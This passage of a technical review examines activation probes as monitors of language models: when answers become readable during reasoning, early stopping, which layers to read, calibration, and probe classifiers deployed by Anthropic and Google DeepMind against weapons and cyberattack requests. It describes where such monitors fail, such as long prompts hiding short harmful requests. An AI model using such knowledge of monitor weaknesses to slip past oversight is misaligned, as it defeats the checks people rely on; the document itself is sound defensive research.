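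Four tokens are barely the start of a sentence, so the probe must have relied mostly on the question. David compared the probe with output entropy and text length, which did much worse, but not with a classifier that saw only the question. The model also had to finish within 512 tokens, so some answers marked wrong may have been unfinished. In another study, Qwen3-8B used about 5,000 tokens per problem on MATH-500, a sample of the same dataset.

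Within each of David's balanced groups, the probe's accuracy stays nearly constant as the reasoning gets longer. It seems to fall when all the problems are pooled because short, easy solutions end early, and the 566 problems left at 512 tokens are mostly hard. Comparisons of early and late tokens should therefore follow the same problems throughout or use positions relative to the end of each solution.

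### Stopping a chain of thought early

If an answer is settled well before the text ends, a system can stop generating there and save the remaining tokens. Unlike early exit by layer, this method still runs every layer for each token written. The amount of text that can be cut without losing accuracy roughly indicates how late in the text the answer settles.

Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 once the attention probe was confident enough and used the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU, a threshold of 95% saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved 50% of the tokens and kept the same share of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues stopped the 8B model on MATH once their probe gave an intermediate answer at least an 85% chance of being correct. This saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%.

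Xiang, Ji and colleagues used stated confidence instead in *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026). Whenever Qwen3 wrote a word such as "Wait", they asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how sufficient its reasoning was so far, and they stopped it only at a score of 100. The table shows how much shorter the responses became, and its last column gives the accuracy of the unmodified 14B model. OlympiadBench is a set of olympiad-level problems.

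| Benchmark | Cut, Qwen3-8B | Cut, Qwen3-14B | Cut, Qwen3-32B | Accuracy, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 49% | 50% | 96.2% |
| MATH-500 | 53% | 50% | 41% | 95.4% |
| AMC 2023 | 38% | 39% | 32% | 97.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 33% | 33% | 25% | 67.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 10% | 21% | 18% | 65.7% |

Overall accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in each model. The cuts were smallest on the two benchmarks the models failed most often, as one would expect if answers to harder questions settle later in the text. The size of the cuts also depends on how much a model repeats itself and how well it judges its own reasoning.

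A more basic objection is that closing the reasoning section does not always end the reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, used two existing early-stopping methods to choose where to insert the marker that normally ends a chain of thought. In some cases, the model kept reasoning where its answer should have been, with more uses of "Wait", and then wrote a second end marker.

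This happened in 16% to 34% of responses from two of the four models, depending on the method, and in less than 3% from the other two. In a 14B model trained on R1's outputs, it happened with one method on 3% of GSM8K problems and 27% of AIME problems. On MATH, the rate was low when the method removed less than 20% of the reasoning and reached about 40% when it removed more than 90%.

Reasoning that continued after the inserted stop marker probably helped the model answer correctly. When Koh and colleagues increased the model's attention to the marker, it stopped properly more often. Accuracy fell from 92% to 80% on the 99 MATH problems where the model had kept reasoning, but rose from 86% to 90% on the other 401. When a system inserts the marker and accuracy holds up, reasoning after the marker may therefore account for some of that accuracy.

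The objection affects some experiments more than others. Boppana and colleagues allowed only one token for a forced answer, so the model could not continue reasoning. Their early-stopping test used the probe's prediction instead, and Zhang and colleagues used an answer already in the text. Xiang and colleagues inserted the marker, but they counted all the tokens generated, and Qwen3-14B was one of the models that rarely resumed reasoning.

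Forced answers have a different weakness, because an abrupt interruption is unlike anything in the model's normal output. In the 14B and 32B models trained on R1's outputs, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, while the probe did not. A forced answer can therefore be wrong because the model handled the interruption badly, even though its answer was already readable.

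### Along the text or along the layers

Boppana and colleagues trained a probe at every layer. They report in the main text that answers were readable in the second half of R1's layers and the last three quarters of GPT-OSS-120B's, but their detailed plots show R1's answers becoming readable abruptly at layer 20 of 61, a third of the way up. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, R1's answers were readable in the same range, from layer 20 to layer 60, but less accurately and later in the text.

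The best layer within that range moved for R1, from 32 on MMLU to 39 or 52 on GPQA-Diamond, depending on the analysis. For GPT-OSS-120B, it moved from 17 to 16. These shifts may mean little, because the answer can be read from so many layers.

An important weakness of the comparison is that the researchers used the MMLU probes on GPQA-Diamond without retraining them. The probes could detect only the kind of signal they had been trained on, so they might have missed a different one at other layers. Fine-tuning on 19 GPQA-Diamond questions barely changed accuracy, but 19 questions are too few to rule this out. However, forced answering, which needs no trained probe, showed the same delay along the text.

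Lugoloobi and colleagues separately check correctness probes. The table shows the best layer on validation problems, with benchmarks ordered roughly from easiest to hardest for people.

| Model | Layers | GSM8K | MATH | AMC | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28 | 23 | 27 | – | 13 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 24 | 17 | 17 | 12 | 24 |
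| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 24 | 16 | 15 | 13 | 19 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 24 | 17 | 15 | 16 | 10 |

The best layer for probing moves steadily later on harder benchmarks only in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In GPT-OSS-20B, the best layer for AIME went from the last layer at low effort to layer 10 at high effort, probably because the model got so few problems wrong at high effort. On GSM8K and MATH, changing the effort moved the best layer by at most two layers. These probes read only the end of the prompt, so they can't show what happens during the reasoning.

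Han and colleagues' puzzle results rule out a simple version of the layer explanation, in which the final answer is present but deeper in the network. They tested layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32 of a 32-layer model. The next candidate became readable from layer 20, but readings of the final answer stayed near chance at all five layers.

In reasoning models, difficulty seems to make the answer readable mainly at later tokens rather than in later layers. This is consistent with the family stories, where answers settled several layers later on longer problems, because those models had to finish in a single pass. A reasoning model can spread the same work over many tokens, each of which needs only a small step. A shift of a few layers could still occur at the hardest tokens, but none of these studies would have detected it. The evidence is also stronger for which answer a model will give than for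 whether it will be right, because Zhang and colleagues and David both probed only the last layer.

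## Choosing the layers a monitor reads

If a signal appears a few layers deeper on harder tasks, a monitor could follow it by changing the layer it reads. Switching layers helps only if reading a fixed layer is noticeably less accurate and the monitor rarely switches to the wrong one. Designers can choose from four policies.

| Policy | What it needs | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
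| One fixed layer | A default such as the midpoint, or one labelled dataset | One probe | Loses accuracy on tasks where another layer is better |
| One layer per task type | Labelled examples of every type, and a way to recognise the type | One probe per type | Uses the wrong probe on misclassified or unfamiliar tasks |
| Several layers combined | Labelled examples and a rule for combining layers | Several probes, or one large one | Weak layers add noise, and a large probe can overfit |
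| A layer chosen for each input | A selector, and calibrated probes at every candidate layer | Several probes and the selector | The selector picks the wrong layer |

The model computes every layer's vector anyway, so reading more of them adds little computation. Most of the effort goes into collecting labelled examples and maintaining the probes.

### One fixed layer

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* measured how much accuracy a monitor loses by reading a fixed layer. The study gave three models true and hallucinated answers from TruthfulQA and the dialogue datasets HaluEval and FaithDial, then trained a logistic regression at every layer to distinguish the two kinds of answer. The table shows the best layers.

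| Model | Layers | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

A model's best layer moved by at most two positions between datasets, while the best layers of different models differed by up to six positions on the same dataset. For tasks as similar as these, choosing a new layer therefore matters more when the model changes than when the dataset does.

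The next table gives the average AUROC over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Layers read | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the way up | 0.910 |
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Three quarters of the way up | 0.934 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Best single layer | 0.952 |
| All layers, predictions averaged | 0.944 |
| Five selected layers, predictions averaged | 0.954 |
| Layers weighted separately for each input | 0.928 |

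Always reading the middle layer reduced performance by 0.011 compared with reading the best layer for each combination. The reduction was largest on TruthfulQA, at 0.016. Reading the last layer reduced performance by about three times as much on average.

A fixed layer also makes it easier to avoid inflated results. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tests monitors for AI agents, including on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks that require tools. In the AgentDojo tests, the researchers read Qwen2.5-7B near its midpoint, at the last token of each request, and chose the layer without using calibration or test results.

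Training a monitor on data unlike the data it will be used on can hurt its performance far more than choosing a poor layer. In a small test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the best probe in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* scored 0.943 on supplied answers. The main direction separating true from hallucinated supplied answers scored 0.477, about chance, on answers the model had written itself. Layer choice also matters little in models where no layer adds much information beyond output confidence.

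### One layer per task type

Some monitors don't need a classifier to identify the task type, for example because they run only inside a coding assistant. The policy still needs enough labelled mistakes from each task type to choose a layer reliably for that type.

Much of the benefit of choosing a layer for each task may come from training a new probe for each task, even at the same layer. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, the directions separating true from hallucinated answers were nearly at right angles between datasets, with an average cosine of about 0.12 (1 would mean the same direction). Mistral-7B probes trained on one dataset and adapted with 500 examples from another averaged 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on the target dataset. A fair test would train a separate probe for each task at one shared layer, then measure how much changing the layer adds.

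### Searching for a layer automatically

Trying every layer takes little compute with linear probes. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* reports that, after one forward pass per example to collect the vectors, scoring all the layers on 5,000 examples took about 30 seconds on one graphics processor.

A more economical search helps when each probe takes long to train. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, used Bayesian optimisation, which works as follows:

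1. Train and score probes at a few random layers.
2. Fit a smooth curve through the scores, with an estimate of its uncertainty at each untested layer.
3. Test the layer with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far.
4. Update the curve and repeat.

Liang and Wang used three random layers and five further steps, so their search tested at most eight layers. They selected layer 22 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, well above the 12 to 14 in the table for the base model. But they were detecting individual made-up names, dates and citations in long texts, and they scored layers by the share of these that a probe caught at a 10% false-alarm rate. They report layer 29 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, so their numbering may count the raw token vectors as a layer.

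An automatic search can also choose a layer where the probe relies mostly on the wording. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) trained probes to detect implied harm in instructions to robots. For two models that control robots, the unrestricted search tended to choose layers near the input. In four of five runs on one of these models, it chose the raw token vectors, which the model had not yet processed. Probes on those vectors had AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00.

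The researchers therefore excluded the first quarter of the layers in every model, and set this rule before seeing any results from the restricted search. In some models, the chosen layer still varied with how the data was split. Over five splits, the search selected layer 14 every time in Llama-2, but layers 22, 15, 11, 24 and 21 in one of the robot models.

*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) found the same problem when predicting how sensitive models are to shortcuts in physics questions. The best layer was 44 of 64 in a DeepSeek model, with an AUROC of 0.703, and the raw token vectors in a Llama model, with 0.702. Despite the similar scores, the paper made no monitoring claim for Llama because the signal there came from the words.

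### Combining several layers

Averaging over layers removes the need to identify a single best one. The method in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, called LayerMix, scores every layer by cross-validation on the training data, keeps the best five, trains a probe at each, and averages their predicted probabilities:

p = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅) / 5

The five layers are usually adjacent. Averaging them beat the best single layer in all nine combinations, by 0.0004 to 0.0086 AUROC (0.002 on average), and the difference was statistically significant in six. The comparison favored the single layer, because the researchers picked it using its final scores but chose the five using only training data.

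The gain over the middle layer was larger, at 0.013. With the threshold set to catch 90% of hallucinations, that gain meant 15% to 20% fewer false alarms. Averaging anywhere from three to ten selected layers gave nearly the same score, 0.952 to 0.954. Averaging every layer gave only 0.944, probably because the weak early layers counted as much as the good ones.

Another way to combine layers is to join their vectors end to end and train one probe on the result. A linear probe on joined vectors adds up one score per layer:

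score = w(1) · h(1) + w(2) · h(2) + … + w(L) · h(L) + b

Training all the weights together lets one layer correct for noise in another, but it requires fitting many more weights. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, joining layers from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up gave an AUROC of 0.870, lower than any of the three layers alone. Anthropic's probe for harmful content, by contrast, improved as it read more layers. The amount of training data may explain the difference, although the tasks also differ.

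Reading more of the network can also make up for a probe's simplicity. *GateWatch* (2026) builds monitors from a handful of logical gates so that people can read the rule behind each alarm. A five-gate monitor that read only the last token at layer 20 scored 7.64 points below a more complex probe. Reading all layers and tokens closed most of that gap, but this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the extra layers from that of the extra tokens.

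### Measuring agreement between layers

A monitor can also use how much the layers agree. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an answer that forms gradually over the second half of the network deserves more trust than one that changes drastically in the last few layers, even if the final probabilities are the same.

One study used a classifier to predict whether tool calls by three Llama models were right. It used the logit lens to decode a provisional version of the call at each layer, then measured how similar each version was to the final call. The classifier based its predictions on these similarities and the output probability.

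To measure usefulness, Subramani and colleagues gave 1 point for executing a correct tool call, 0 for executing nothing, and a penalty for executing a wrong call. For Llama 3 8B, their best classifier earned 0.144 points per call, averaged over a wide range of penalties, compared with 0.118 for the best method that only recalibrated the output probability. However, the classifier was no better calibrated than the recalibrated probability, and the output probability was about three times as important to it as any single layer. The classifiers also did no better than recalibration on tools absent from their training data.

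Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026), in *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, compare layers without decoding any words. They apply the softmax to the numbers in each layer's vector, which turns the vector into a distribution over its own dimensions, and compute the KL divergence between every pair of layers:

S(i, j) = KL(softmax(h(i) / τ) ‖ softmax(h(j) / τ))

The temperature τ controls how evenly the softmax spreads the probability. A 32-layer model gives a map of 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers, while a single vector of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096. A set of decision trees then uses the map to predict whether the answer is right.

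Badash and colleagues compared the maps with linear probes using the area under the precision–recall curve, a ranking score that is more informative than AUROC when one class is rare. The maps scored 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points lower than the probes when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, but 1.0 to 2.9 points higher on new datasets. The maps may transfer better because they discard the directions in which a dataset's topic appears.

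Both methods, trained on the uncompressed Qwen3-14B, were also tested on a version compressed to four bits per weight. The maps ranked answers slightly better (0.820 against 0.800). Their probabilities were also closer to the outcomes, averaging 0.370 against 0.317 on a score of one minus the squared error. But giving every answer a 50% chance of being right would score 0.75, so neither method's probabilities would be usable without recalibration.

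### A layer chosen for each input

Cross-layer attention probing (the last row of the AUROC table) learns how much weight to give each layer on each input. It scored 0.928, below the plain middle-layer probe at 0.941. It was designed for text that a model generates, but this test used supplied answers, so it may do better on generated text.

To see how accurate a selector has to be, suppose a monitor handles equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and its probes have these invented AUROCs at three relative depths.

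| | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Hard task | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

A perfect selector would read depth 0.58 on easy tasks and 0.83 on hard ones. Compared with that selector, a monitor fixed at 0.70 loses 0.02 on easy tasks and 0.01 on hard ones, or 0.015 on average. This makes 0.70 the best fixed choice, since the average loss is 0.020 at 0.58 and 0.025 at 0.83.

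A selector that mistakes an easy task for a hard one reads depth 0.83 and loses 0.05. The opposite mistake loses 0.04, so the average is 0.045 per mistake if both are equally common. With error rate e, the selector beats the fixed monitor when:

0.045 × e < 0.015, so e < 1/3

A selector that is wrong 10% of the time would gain about 0.01 AUROC over the fixed monitor. This estimate assumes that every question contributes equally to AUROC, which is only approximately true.

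The limit depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If 90% of them are easy, a fixed monitor at 0.58 loses only 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004 on average. A selector loses an average of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.049 per mistake, so it must err less than about 8% of the time to beat the fixed monitor. Sending doubtful cases to 0.70 would reduce the average loss per mistake, because the loss there is at most 0.02.

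A selector that detects hard tasks also provides direct evidence that the answer may be wrong, so its output might be more useful as an extra input to a single probe than for choosing which layer to read.

### Putting scores on one scale

If a monitor reads different layers for different inputs, a given score must correspond to the same chance of error at every layer before one threshold can work for all of them. The probes are trained separately, on vectors that differ in length and in how well they distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A score of 2 might mean a 73% chance of error at one layer and 88% at another. A single cutoff on raw scores would then flag too many answers at one layer and too few at the other, even if both probes rank their own inputs well.

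Platt scaling corrects this by fitting two numbers per layer on held-out examples:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a(ℓ) · score + b(ℓ)))

Suppose a = 0.5 and b = 0 at layer 12, and a = 1.5 and b = −1 at layer 24. A score of 2 becomes 0.73 at layer 12 and 0.88 at layer 24, so a threshold of 0.80 flags only the second. Scores keep their order within each layer, but their order across layers can change. Isotonic regression is more flexible and fits any curve that never goes down. Another option is to sort scores into bins and replace each score with the share of errors in its bin. With 25 bins, Subramani and colleagues cut the calibration error of Llama 3 8B's output probability from 0.184 to 0.041.

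Calibrated probabilities also let designers derive the threshold from costs. If a right tool call is worth 1, doing nothing is worth 0 and a wrong call costs c, Subramani and colleagues show that the agent should execute a call only when:

P(right) > c / (1 + c)

The threshold is 0.5 when a wrong call does as much harm as a right call does good, and 0.9 when the harm is nine times the good.

Designers can instead set each layer's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate, but this takes many harmless examples. With 500 examples, the threshold for a 1% rate depends on only the five highest scores. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* used thresholds set for a 1% rate and describes its detection rates as only indicative because those thresholds were noisy. Calibration can also fail on a new task even when the ranking remains accurate, as happened when Zhang and colleagues moved a probe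 from MATH to AIME. A monitor that changes layers with the task therefore needs calibration data for each combination of layer and task it uses.

### What AI labs read in deployed systems

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published details of probes for their commercial models. These probes are meant to detect harmful requests or answers rather than uncertainty, but their designers also had to choose which layers to read.

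*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that Anthropic trained on the joined vectors from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get around the model's safeguards, with the threshold set so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe read all layers, and more succeeded when it read fewer.

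Reading the extra layers takes very little compute. A linear probe on L layers with d numbers each needs about 2 × L × d operations per token. With 46 layers of 4,096 numbers, that is about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

The system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the probe as a first filter and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate language-model classifier. It then takes a weighted average of the two logits, with 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. This system also makes a choice for each input, but it chooses whether to run a second model rather than which layer to read.

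Google DeepMind's probes read one layer, halfway through the model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes Google has deployed. The researchers did not compare their probes with ones that read every layer, and they list this as a limitation. The two labs' results therefore don't show how much Google's probes would gain from reading more layers.

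Kramár and colleagues compared many ways of combining tokens, all at the same layer. The table shows results on very long prompts, most of which consist of harmless code. They trained the probes and set the thresholds on shorter prompts.

| How the probe combines tokens | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens (linear probe) | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average over all tokens (attention probe) | 87.9% | 0.0% |
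| Highest average in any ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single token, 20 sets of weights | 0.0% | 82.1% |

Averaging scores over hundreds of thousands of tokens hides a short harmful request. Taking the single highest score causes false alarms, because a longer text has more chances to contain one misleading token. The ten-token window avoids most errors of both kinds because it requires several neighbouring tokens to score highly.

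### Layers or tokens in a chain of thought

A monitor for a reasoning model can read from dozens of layers and thousands of written tokens. The evidence favours improving the choice of tokens first. On short answers, moving from the middle layer to the best one raised AUROC by about 0.01. In DeepSeek-R1, replacing a single-token probe with an attention probe raised the accuracy of predicting the final answer from 32% to 88%. The answer was also readable in most of the layers, so the choice of layer need not be exact.

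These figures come from different tasks and measures, so they don't give an exact exchange rate between layers and tokens. Anthropic's probe benefited from work on both. Cunningham and colleagues faced the problem that each label applies to a whole exchange, although the harmful part may come late. They average the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time, giving z(t), and weight the training loss at each position by:

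weight(t) = e^z(t) / Σ e^z(j), summed over all positions j

If a harmless opening scores −4 and a harmful passage scores 2, the opening gets about 0.2% of the weight, so the probe can rate it as harmless without a large penalty. Attacks succeeded most often against a probe with neither the averaging nor the weighting, and least often against one with both.

Correctness labels have the same problem, because a solution can be sound for 3,000 tokens and then go wrong in one step. The same weighting might help, but long solutions also contain many hesitations that the model later resolves. A monitor that uses the highest score in a solution could flag it mainly because it is long, so the monitor's designers should compare false alarm rates on short and long solutions.

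Limited storage is also a reason to train on more tokens from fewer layers. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, each of which produces a vector of 5,120 numbers per token. A 7,000-token chain of thought therefore produces about 1.4 billion numbers, which take up 2.9 gigabytes at two bytes each. A single layer takes up 72 megabytes, so a team could store one layer for 4,000 chains of thought in the same space as every layer for 100.

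A sensible order is to start with one layer near the midpoint, compare ways of selecting and pooling tokens there, and then test other layers with the best method. The layer search comes second because the best layer can depend on the token, as it did for Gemma's stated confidence. If several neighbouring layers score about the same, averaging them is safer than building a selector.
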